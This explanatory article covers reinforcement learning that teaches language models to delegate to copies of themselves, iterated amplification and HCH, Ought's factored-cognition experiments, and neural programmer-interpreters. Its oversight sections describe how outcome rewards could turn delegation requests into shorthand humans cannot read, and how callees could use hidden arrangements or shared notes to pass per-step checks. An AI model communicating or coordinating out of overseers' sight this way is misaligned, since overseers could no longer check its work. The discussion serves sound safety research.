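# Training language models by reinforcement learning to delegate to copies of themselves

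## What it means for a model to learn to delegate

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often run these models as agents, in which the model writes a command or a short program, the surrounding software executes it, and the model reads the result before writing again. One such command can start a second copy of the same model, give it part of the work and return its output. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer this kind of command.

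Delegation is useful mainly because several copies of a model can read far more text than one can. A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can read at once. Each new copy starts with an empty window, and the copies can read at the same time. But being able to start copies doesn't make a model good at delegating, which requires deciding when a copy is worth starting, what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Researchers have recently begun to train language models to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, which means letting the model try, scoring the result and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well.

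### One question, three ways of answering it

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons live. An episode lasts four to five hours and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens; the longest inputs join 24 episodes and reach 1.3 million. A typical question asks how many spells a named player cast, or which spell each character cast first. The correct answers come from statistics that fans of the show had already compiled by hand. No single step is hard for a person, but the questions are difficult because there is so much text and because the players discuss one spell for many turns, come back to it an hour later, or revise what happened after the fact.

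A model with a 32,000-token window, working alone, cannot read a whole episode to count the spells one player cast. It can have the software search for the word "cast" and read the matching lines, but it will miss spells the player casts just by naming them and count spells the player only considers casting. Searching works less well than reading even for a strong model. Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 with a keyword search tool and up to five steps scored 16 points lower on single episodes than GPT-5 reading the whole text.

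A programmer can instead fix a pipeline in advance, so that the steps are the same for every question. In one such design, chain-of-agents, the first model call reads the first chunk of the transcript and writes a summary. The second reads the next chunk together with that summary, and so on until a last call writes the answer.

In the third way, the model chooses the steps. It checks the length of the transcript, writes a few lines of code to split it into chunks, starts a copy of itself on each chunk and adds up the results. If it were asked for the last spell of the episode instead, it could start one copy on the last chunk and ignore the rest.

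*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on these transcripts with an open model of 30 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lone model and the pipeline both averaged 0.203, while the model that chose its own calls averaged 0.320. The best of 25 attempts by the lone model, picked using the right answer, still averaged only 0.291. On questions where both the delegating model and the lone model scored above zero, the delegating model took 175 seconds and the lone model took 13.

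These numbers are weaker evidence for letting a model choose its own calls than they look. Gandhi and colleagues trained the lone model and the delegating model each for its own way of working, but they ran the pipeline on the lone model's weights, which had not been trained on the pipeline's steps. The delegating model's instructions already recommended chunks of 32,000 characters and forbade keyword search. The lone model was trained with a 32,000-token window and tested with a 256,000-token one, which could hold the test transcripts, but it still relied on the search habits it had learned with the smaller window. The result supports training a model for the setting in which it will run, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from letting the model choose its calls.

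### Callers, callees and the tree they form

In simplified form, the delegating model's program for the spell question might look like this:

```
chunks = split(transcript, 32000)
goal   = "List each spell this player casts in the text, in order."
lists  = run_all(launch_subagent(goal, c) for c in chunks)
finish(count(lists))
```

The model instance that writes and runs these lines is the caller. An episode of 55,000 tokens is roughly 220,000 characters, so the program starts seven copies, each of which is a callee. The request is everything the caller passes to a callee, here the goal and one chunk. The return is what the callee passes back, here a list of spells. The caller normally receives only this list, not what the callee thought or tried while producing it. Requests and returns together form the interface. Research papers sometimes call the caller a parent, orchestrator or root, and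 the callee a child, subagent or worker.

"Copy" means that caller and callee share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour. They differ only in their input text. A callee can therefore do anything its caller can, including starting more callees. All the calls in one attempt form an execution tree. The original task is at depth 0, the seven callees are at depth 1, and if one of them splits its chunk again, the new callees are at depth 2. Gandhi and colleagues allowed depth 2 on the transcripts, but nearly all successful attempts stopped at depth 1, which makes sense for a task that can be solved by splitting once.

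### The decisions a model can learn

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, breaks the work of a delegating model into five choices: when to start a helper, which helper to pick, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. If every helper is a copy of the model, there is no need to choose between them. Communication is easier to study as two decisions, what to ask and what material to send with the question. Zhang found no method up to May 2026 that explicitly trained the choice of when to stop. Most of what follows therefore covers four decisions: when to start a helper, what to ask it, what material to give it and how to combine the results.

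A model learning to delegate has to learn whether to call a copy of itself at all. Each call takes time and loses information, because the copy sees only the request. On an easier task, where one email in an inbox held the answer, Gandhi and colleagues found that the delegating model learned faster at first but ended at the same level as the model working alone.

Learning to delegate includes learning what to ask. A caller that asks seven copies "How many spells does she cast?" gets back seven numbers it can only add, but if it asks them to list the spells in order, it can check for duplicates. A caller that plans to process the answers in code also has to ask for a format its code can parse.

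The caller must learn what context to pass to each callee. If it splits the transcript of a role-playing game at the wrong line, a player announces a spell in one chunk and the dice roll that determines its outcome is in the next. If the question names a character and the transcript labels lines by player, each callee also needs to know who plays whom. The caller may have this information and fail to send it.

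A model that delegates must also learn how to combine what its callees return. Adding seven numbers is easy in code, but two callees may have listed the same spell because the players' discussion of it ran across the cut. Models also find plain aggregation harder than one might expect. On the synthetic half of their test, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every item, which left little to do except find and count the relevant items. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

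### How reward changes the decisions

In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. For a language model the action is the next token and the policy is the network itself, written $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ for its weights. A rollout $\tau$ is one complete attempt at a task, from the question to the final answer, calls included. The reward $R(\tau)$ is a number that scores the attempt, and an outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right. Training looks for weights that raise the average reward over attempts:

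$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Nobody can differentiate through a scorer that compares a count with an answer key. Policy gradient methods get around this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the slope of the average reward into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

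The term $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Text from outside, such as the transcript, adds nothing to the gradient. In practice, the trainer samples some attempts, computes the weight change that would make each one more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the attempt's reward. The model also writes the line of code that launches a callee, so that line becomes more or less likely along with the rest of the attempt.

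With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula strengthens successes and ignores failures. Subtracting a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward on this question, lets the model learn from failures too. The difference $A = R - b$, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it. Subtracting $b$ does not change the average gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the attempt itself, because probabilities sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is therefore zero. A well-chosen baseline also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

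An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with each other. In its usual form the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Suppose the player really cast nine spells, and four attempts go as follows. (The attempts are invented, and the scoring is all-or-nothing to keep the arithmetic short.)

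| Attempt | What happens | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven callees, all lists correct | 9 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | No callees, keyword search | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | Seven callees, one misses a spell | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | Seven callees, one misses a spell, another lists one twice | 9 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO then multiplies the gradient of every token in an attempt by that attempt's advantage, and caps how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Gandhi and colleagues use a similar method that subtracts the mean reward of the *other* attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Here that gives advantages of +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3, which differ from GRPO's only in scale.

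If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that never delegates well by chance will not learn to delegate this way, which is one reason researchers often start from a model that already delegates a little.

### One reward for many decisions

In attempt 3 in the table, the caller split the transcript sensibly, wrote a good question, and got back six correct lists out of seven. All of this receives −1, as does the one mistake. In attempt 4, two callees made mistakes that cancelled out, and both mistakes receive +1. Working out which decisions in a long attempt deserve the reward or the blame is the problem of credit assignment.

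Some of this evens out over many questions, since correct lists lead to correct totals more often than faulty ones do. But this takes a great many attempts, and probably more as the tree grows. Zhang argues informally, without a proof or a rate, that under one shared final reward each decision's contribution gets harder to tell from noise as the attempt grows. Moonshot AI reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for the delegating version of its model Kimi K2.5. Contributions are also very uneven. One message that a plan cannot work may rescue the whole attempt, yet under a uniform reward it earns the same as the routine messages around it.

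The decision whether to call is also hard to evaluate. The caller in attempt 1 used callees and reached nine, but that attempt gives no evidence of whether it would have reached nine without them. Comparing attempts helps with the first decision, because all four start from the same text. Ten steps in, each attempt has its own history, and usually no other attempt shares that history but makes a different choice. Zhang concludes that ordinary attempts cannot show the effect of a call at a given point unless both calling and not calling occur there often enough, or the researcher adds assumptions.

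### Prompted, imitated and reinforced delegation

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to get a model to delegate, and much of the published work on delegation involves no training. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tried three approaches in *Recursive Language Models*.

Zhang and colleagues first used a prompt to tell GPT-5 that it could query another model (in these runs the smaller GPT-5-mini) from inside its code. The prompt included examples and urged GPT-5 to query the other model as much as possible. They did not change GPT-5's weights, so the result depended on how GPT-5 already behaved. With the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, made thousands of calls on basic tasks, and they had to add a line warning it against this.

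Their second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-Coder. They collected 2,250 of the larger model's attempts, threw out those that scored zero or ended after a single turn, and kept about 1,000. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28% across four tests. However, imitation also passes on mistakes. The larger model had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of its turns, and the small model did much better once a program had corrected these mistakes in the training data.

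Reinforcement learning is mathematically close to imitation, since both raise $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ for chosen attempts. Imitation takes the attempts from another model and weights them equally, while reinforcement learning takes the model's own attempts and weights each by its advantage, so the model can learn ways of delegating that no teacher showed it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, with four attempts per question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, and it also improved on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

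Real systems combine these routes. The delegating model that scored 0.320 on the transcripts had a prompt full of advice and was also trained by reinforcement learning. The reward still changed its behavior. Between training steps 40 and 80, the model started printing the entire transcript into its own context window, which overflowed, and then went back to cutting up the transcript and delegating.

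That freedom to depart from any teacher could affect oversight as well as performance, because the calls a model learns may not stay readable enough for a person to check one at a time. In the spell example, a person could check the work by reading the one-sentence English request, spending perhaps twenty minutes reading the chunk, and comparing the returned list against it. Factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem through many small questions, each answered by someone who sees only a small part of the whole, relied on pieces of roughly this kind. An outcome reward measures only the final count, so it gives attempt 4 the same reward as attempt 1. It would also give the same reward if the requests had shrunk to a shorthand that the copies could follow but a human reader could not.

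## What oversight by factored cognition asks of a decomposition

Researchers turned to factored cognition to train AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can grade. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drove well. It is much harder to judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and evidence from the real city would take about ten years. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person could still produce a training signal for such a question by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of an AI assistant, a method they called iterated amplification.

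### A person who consults copies of an assistant

Iterated amplification needs a person, $H$, and an assistant, $X$, which is a neural network that answers questions. $H$ reads a hard question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of $X$ answers. $H$ reads that answer, writes the next subquestion, and after a few rounds answers the original question. $H$ is the caller, and the copies of $X$ are the callees. For the transit question, $H$ might ask what each design would cost, how useful it would be and what could go wrong, and then decide how much each of these matters.

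The developers then train $X$ to give the team's final answer in a single step, without the subquestions. The team improves as $X$ does, so the developers keep training $X$ on the team's new answers. At the start, $X$ answers at random and $H$ works more or less alone. $X$ first learns the questions that $H$ can answer unaided, then the questions that $H$ can answer with help on those, and so on. To save $H$'s time, the developers train a second network to imitate $H$'s subquestions and final answers, and use it in place of $H$ when the team produces training data for $X$.

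Paul Christiano also described where this cycle would end if every round of training worked perfectly. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) he imagines a person with access to a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would, if the person had access to the machine. The name HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", so it contains itself. If $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ means a person answering questions with access to a model $M$, then HCH is a model that satisfies

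$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$$

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of people consulting each other. The main reason Hubinger gives to think it might be safe is that only people do the thinking, and the developers can control what those people do. He accepts that the people could still go wrong, by accident or on purpose.

A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, objected that the equation probably has many solutions, some of them weird. If, for example, the person answers a question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, every possible reply satisfies the equation. The scheme therefore depends on people breaking questions into easier ones and answering the easiest ones themselves.

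### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on small problems with known answers so they could measure how well it worked. A hand-written algorithm served as $H$. In each task, $X$ received a set of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and answered questions about them.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm split it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
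| Permutation powering | Where does an element land after $k$ steps? | Ask about half the steps, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable? | Ask for the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does this group of vertices carry? | Ask for a vertex nearer the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Ask for the first vertex on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
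| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill in one blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

To find where an element lands after 13 steps, for example, the algorithm splits the question into two six-step questions, the second starting from the answer to the first, and looks up the last step. Splitting every question down to single steps would still take 13 lookups, so recursion alone doesn't reduce the work. $X$ reduces it by learning to answer the six-step questions directly.

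$X$ learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a network that Christiano and colleagues trained on the correct answers. That network needed tens of millions of examples, while the algorithm had to demonstrate its splits tens of thousands of times at most, so splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Some errors also built up because the team needed several of $X$'s answers to be right at once, which made it slightly less accurate on questions at one level than $X$ was on the level below.

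An algorithm made every split in the experiments, so they don't show whether people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Christiano and colleagues also note that the tree of subquestions is thrown away after training. $X$ answers in one step and may have learned a completely different way of reaching the answer. Nobody can read its reasoning afterwards, so the case for trusting $X$ rests on how people produced its training data.

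### People who saw only part of the problem

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the part that the algorithm had replaced. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast copies of yourself to help. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 copies of its own. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of copies could solve if nobody in it saw the whole problem.

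Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. In most sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and could pass subquestions to others. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the group finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached its most difficult part.

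In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how Ought also had programmers work in relay in the autumn of 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then left notes and code for the next. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 people passed along a mistake in a single line of code that nobody had time to find. These results are weak evidence against splitting up problems, because most of the players were new to the game and only 25 problems got more than five players.

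In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers to having them judge answers. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* describes the problem as hiring experts who can't be trusted and who work only for a feedback signal, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. *What we do and why* (2019) reports experiments in which a judge had to find out what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer.

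These trees became too large to finish. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for these rules and for music reviews, and Ought decided that its own staff would have to design better ones. It said it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

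In a smaller experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review, make a true or false claim about it, and support the claim with subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge then saw only one step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. With the best settings, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and with other reasonable settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Different judges often gave the same step very different ratings.

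### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Ought (2022) later made a more general argument for this kind of work. It distinguishes supervising a system's outcomes, which means adjusting its parts in whatever way improves the final score, from supervising its process, which means judging each part by whether it does its own job well. Ought compares process supervision to the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch. They had never watched it unfold in space, but they understood its parts and the plan that connected them.

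Ought prefers process supervision because it works even for questions with no measurable outcome, such as the effects of a policy decades from now, and because it leaves no outcome measure for a capable system to game. But Ought expects constant pressure to train on outcomes instead. A developer can start with a sensible division of labour and then train all the parts together on one overall score. This training raises the score but "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can understand a part by looking at it alone.

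Ought's approach allows a system to choose how to split its own tasks, since people can demonstrate and judge splitting like any other task. Ought's example of a mixed approach is WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. It learned to write search queries from ratings of its final answers, so no one had to judge each query.

### Four conditions for checking the pieces

In all of these schemes, a person who approves each step is supposed to learn something about the whole answer. That works only under four conditions. The person must understand the messages, see everything that influenced each step, be able to tell a good step from a bad one, and know that good steps add up to a good answer. The spell-counting example and Ought's experiments can illustrate these conditions.

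Plain meaning requires that a request or return mean the same thing to the models as it does to a human reader. Suppose the callees learn to leave out spells cast in the last few lines of a chunk because the caller has learned to count those itself. The request still reads "list each spell" and the total is still right, but a person comparing the list with the chunk can't tell whether a missing spell is a mistake or part of this arrangement. A commenter on the relay experiment describes a similar requirement, that all messages be in plain English and visible to the operator. The same discussion includes a warning that training doesn't ensure this by default, just as employees may learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

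Isolation means that a callee works only from the material passed to it in its request. If callees could also read a shared folder, one of them might find a note there giving the expected total as nine, and count doubtful spells until it reached that total. A person checking the request, the chunk and the list would see no sign of the note.

Local checking requires that a person can judge a return against its request without redoing the whole task. In Ought's film experiment, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only the quotes had good reason to accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, so no short quote contained it. Strict isolation can make this problem worse, because a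 smaller request leaves out more context. *DAIS* (2026), a method for training models on intermediate questions, sets a related standard, under which a valid subtask must be answerable from the material supplied with it and must cover only one operation.

Composition requires that if every request is answered correctly, the whole answer is correct and still serves its original purpose. Another false claim in Ought's experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Even if both are true, the claim doesn't follow, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice this. A decomposition can also lose the purpose of the question. If a caller compares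 two transit designs only by construction cost and number of passengers, every return can be correct while the answer ignores a district that loses its only bus.

### When a reward selects the decomposition

In iterated amplification, a subquestion enters the training data because $H$ thought it was worth asking. Under an outcome reward, a request only has to help the caller reach correct answers, whether or not a person would find it sensible. The reward measures none of the four conditions, although it may favour some of them indirectly. For example, because language models learn from human text, a callee may often do its best work when the request is clear.

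Christiano and colleagues had already written that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose the decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. That seems right for counting spells, where an answer key exists. But when developers train a model on tasks with answer keys and then use it on questions like the transit design, they have no score for its answers, so the requests and returns may be the main thing a person can check.

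The best argument for letting training on a reward determine the decomposition is that people may not choose one well enough. Ought itself accepts that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that it replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Christiano and colleagues say that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. Hubinger adds that if hard tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, imitating such a tree won't be competitive, so developers would have a strong reason to use something else. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) points to evidence that reasoning models can learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve, which would mean people don't have to do the splitting.

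This defence is weaker for tasks that people already know how to divide. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) finds that human-designed steps suit work with a known process, such as software development. With these steps, the model doesn't have to plan, and the designer can add checks for mistakes that models are known to make.

The main objection is that the reward replaces human judgment, the part of the scheme that people had reason to trust. For Christiano and colleagues, the whole system's aim comes from how the human $H$ splits the question and weighs the answers, which involves value judgments as well as facts. Hubinger's safety argument also requires people to do the thinking at every point in the tree. If a reward shapes the caller's choices, neither argument applies, even if every request is in good English.

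The objection seems right about the original arguments, but learned delegation has one advantage over iterated amplification, because the model still makes calls when it is in use and a person can at least try to read them. Researchers have to test whether the four conditions hold in each trained system, whereas Ought could build some of them into its experiments by having people write the messages and limiting what each person saw.

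Developers could also keep people in charge of how questions are split by training the caller to imitate human decompositions and using rewards only to improve the callees' answers. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human decompositions of estimation questions, and the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so imitation may no longer be the main obstacle. But someone still has to produce good decompositions, and Ought's participants and staff found that difficult.

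## Neural programmer-interpreters and learned recursive subroutines

People can write good decompositions of small algorithmic tasks, and researchers were training neural networks on them well before language models could delegate. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) built a network that does a task by calling subroutines, such as one that adds a single column of digits. The same network runs every subroutine, so caller and callee share weights, as two copies of a language model do. Later researchers trained similar networks with less and less human-written material, but they always kept some, and this material gave the subroutines meanings a person could rely on.

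### How the network makes a call

The neural programmer-interpreter (NPI) acts on an environment such as a scratch pad, a grid of digits with movable pointers. Its core is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next. At step $t$ the core receives what the pointers show ($e_t$), the arguments of the current program ($a_t$, three whole numbers) and an embedding of that program ($p_t$, a list of learned numbers that represents it). An encoder first merges the pointers' view with the arguments:

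$$s_t = f_{enc}(e_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = f_{lstm}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1})$$

Three small networks then turn the hidden state into the outputs:

$$r_t = f_{end}(h_t), \qquad k_t = f_{prog}(h_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = f_{arg}(h_t)$$

The number $r_t$ is the probability that the current program has finished, and above 0.5 control goes back to the caller. The key $k_t$ selects the next program. The software compares it with the stored key of every program in memory and takes the embedding that belongs to the best match:

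$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left(M^{key}_i\right)^{T} k_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = M^{prog}_{i^*}$$

To make the call, the software saves the caller's hidden state and embedding, sets the hidden state to zero, and runs the same core with the new embedding and the new arguments $a_{t+1}$. When the callee finishes, the software restores the caller's state and resumes the caller.

The callee therefore starts with no memory of what the caller did. It returns its result only through the changes it makes to the scratch pad. This design only partly meets the isolation condition, because all calls share one pad and a mark left by one call can affect a later one without appearing in any request.

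### Adding 96 and 125, call by call

For addition, the pad has one row for each input number, one for carried digits and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer, which starts in the rightmost column. Reed and de Freitas's trained network produced the following calls for 96 + 125 (the comments are added, and the single pointer moves are left out):

```
ADD
  ADD1              6 + 5 = 11
    WRITE OUT 1
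    CARRY           put a 1 in the next column's carry row
  LSHIFT            move all four pointers one column left
  ADD1              9 + 2 + 1 = 12
    WRITE OUT 2
    CARRY
  LSHIFT
  ADD1              1 + 1 = 2
    WRITE OUT 2
  LSHIFT
```

ADD calls ADD1, which reads a 6 and a 5, writes 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY. CARRY moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back. Both programs then stop, and ADD resumes with its own hidden state and calls LSHIFT. After the third column, no digits remain, so ADD stops with 221 in the answer row. Anyone who can add on paper can check each line of this record against the pad.

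The network learned to do this from full execution traces. For each step, a trace lists the inputs (the data at the pointers, the current program and its arguments) and the correct outputs (the next program, its arguments and whether to stop). Training raises the probability of those outputs, so the network learns by imitation rather than trial and error. Reed and de Freitas also sampled examples more often from the programs that currently had the largest errors.

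Reed and de Freitas used three tasks, which were addition, bubble sort (repeatedly sweeping through a list and swapping neighbours in the wrong order) and turning a camera around a 3D model of a car until it reaches a target view. One network learned all three along with their subprograms, 21 programs in total. It got 97% of ten-digit additions right, sorted every list of five numbers and reached the target view in 89.9% of test cases with unfamiliar cars. They then froze the network's core and taught it to find the largest number in a list by training only the embeddings of two new programs, one of which calls the existing sorting program. The network's accuracy on the old tasks didn't change.

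NPI generalized well to inputs longer than those it had trained on. After training on lists of 2 to 20 numbers, with 64 traces for each length, it could sort lists of up to about 60. Around that length, its sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. An ordinary LSTM that mapped unsorted lists to sorted ones failed beyond 25 numbers. For addition, NPI trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and was correct at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits.

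Subroutines explain less of the addition result than they seem to. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary LSTM that read the two numbers column by column and wrote each answer digit immediately. With twice as many examples, it worked on numbers of just over 2,000 digits. They concluded that much depends on whether a network can do each step using only nearby digits.

### Recursion and proof

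Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that NPI failed on long lists because it had learned to depend on irrelevant features of its training examples, such as their length. In NPI's version of addition, a single call to ADD loops over all the columns, carrying its hidden state from each column to the next. The state can therefore come to encode patterns that hold only for short numbers.

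Cai and colleagues' remedy was recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller version of the problem. A recursive program needs base cases, which it can finish without calling itself, and reduction rules, which turn every other problem into a smaller one. In recursive addition, ADD stops if no digits are left. Otherwise it calls ADD1, then LSHIFT, then ADD. The new ADD starts with its hidden state at zero, so it has no record of how many columns came before. To teach this behaviour, they rewrote the training traces to include the self-calls.

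| Task | Longest training input | Test input | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 2 numbers | 90 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 numbers | 7 numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 numbers | 20 numbers | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 numbers | 70 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort | one graph, 5 vertices | 5 vertices | 6.7% | 100% |
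| Topological sort | one graph, 5 vertices | 70 vertices | 0% | 100% |
| Addition | 3 digits | up to 5,000 digits | 100% | 100% |

(Quicksort splits a list around one of its values and sorts each side. Topological sort puts the vertices of a graph in an order that respects its arrows.)

The network's accuracy depended on which programs called themselves. When Cai and colleagues made only the outermost bubble sort program recursive, the network sorted 23% of three-number lists and no eight-number lists, because the inner programs still looped once per number.

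On addition, recursion made no difference to the measured accuracy, but it made a proof possible. Each call to the recursive ADD takes a limited number of steps however long the numbers are, and the pointers can show only a limited number of combinations of digits. The set $V$ of everything the network can see in the course of one call is therefore finite. Cai and colleagues checked that

$$\forall i \in V, \quad M(i) \downarrow P(i)$$

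which means that for every sequence of inputs $i$ in $V$, the network $M$ produces the same next step as the correct program $P$. A longer problem leads to more calls, but each of those calls still sees only sequences from $V$. If the network takes the right step on all of them, it adds numbers of any length correctly. Without recursion this argument fails, since the hidden state runs across all the columns and every extra digit creates a sequence that nobody has checked.

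For addition, Cai and colleagues needed 20,181 test problems to cover every possible pair of neighbouring columns. For topological sort, they needed 73 graphs. A single list of ten numbers was enough for quicksort, because the network receives only four yes-or-no facts, such as whether one number is larger than another, and not the numbers themselves.

The proof requires a correct program $P$ to start with, so it shows that the network reproduces a known algorithm. Someone also has to work out every input the network could receive. For bubble sort, this became manageable only after Cai and colleagues replaced the two numbers in the network's input with the result of comparing them. They say the method wouldn't work for images or speech. It wouldn't work for requests in ordinary language either, since nobody can list them all. The idea behind the fresh hidden state carries over to language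 models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a fresh context keeps a language model from learning shortcuts based on text outside its subtask.

### Learning subroutines from flat records

Full traces take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to mark where every subroutine begins and ends. It is much easier to record only the elementary operations, such as a user's mouse clicks or the individual writes and pointer moves in an addition. In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) trained a version of NPI mostly on these flat records.

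The same flat record $\lambda$ can come from many different full traces $\pi$, so their training objective adds up the probability of all of them:

$$L(\theta) = \log \sum_{\pi \in O^{-1}(\lambda)} p(\pi)$$

Here $O^{-1}(\lambda)$ is the set of full traces that contain exactly the operations in $\lambda$. This set grows exponentially with the length of the trace, so Li and colleagues approximated the sum. At each time step they grouped together all partial executions that had completed the same number of operations $i$ and were the same number of calls deep, $l$, and kept one averaged state for each group. In simplified notation, the probability $y$ of being in a group is

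$$y^{t+1}_{i,l} = p(\text{return})\,y^{t}_{i,l+1} + p(\text{operation } i)\,y^{t}_{i-1,l} + p(\text{call})\,y^{t}_{i,l-1}$$

because an execution can arrive there by returning from a deeper call, by performing the next recorded operation or by making a call. The groups form the grid, or lattice, that gives the method its name.

For addition, Li and colleagues used 16 examples of each length from 1 to 10 digits. One in each 16 had a full trace, and the rest had flat records. On tests of up to 1,000 digits, their network did about as well as an NPI trained with full traces for all 160 examples. An NPI trained on only the ten full traces couldn't add numbers longer than ten digits, so Li and colleagues' network learned most of what it needed from the flat records.

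The ten full traces were still needed to choose the subroutines. Li and colleagues write that annotated examples settle "which of infinitely many abstraction hierarchies are preferred". A record of writes and pointer moves is equally consistent with a subroutine that adds a column and then moves left and with one that moves left and then adds. Both give the right sum, and only the annotations identify the division that a person would recognise from school.

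### Reinforcement learning with a test for every subroutine

Early attempts to train NPI by reinforcement learning went badly. In *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018) simplified the core's task by giving it four general patterns for combining programs. That version learned easily from full traces, but REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, failed even on simple recursive programs, as Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*.

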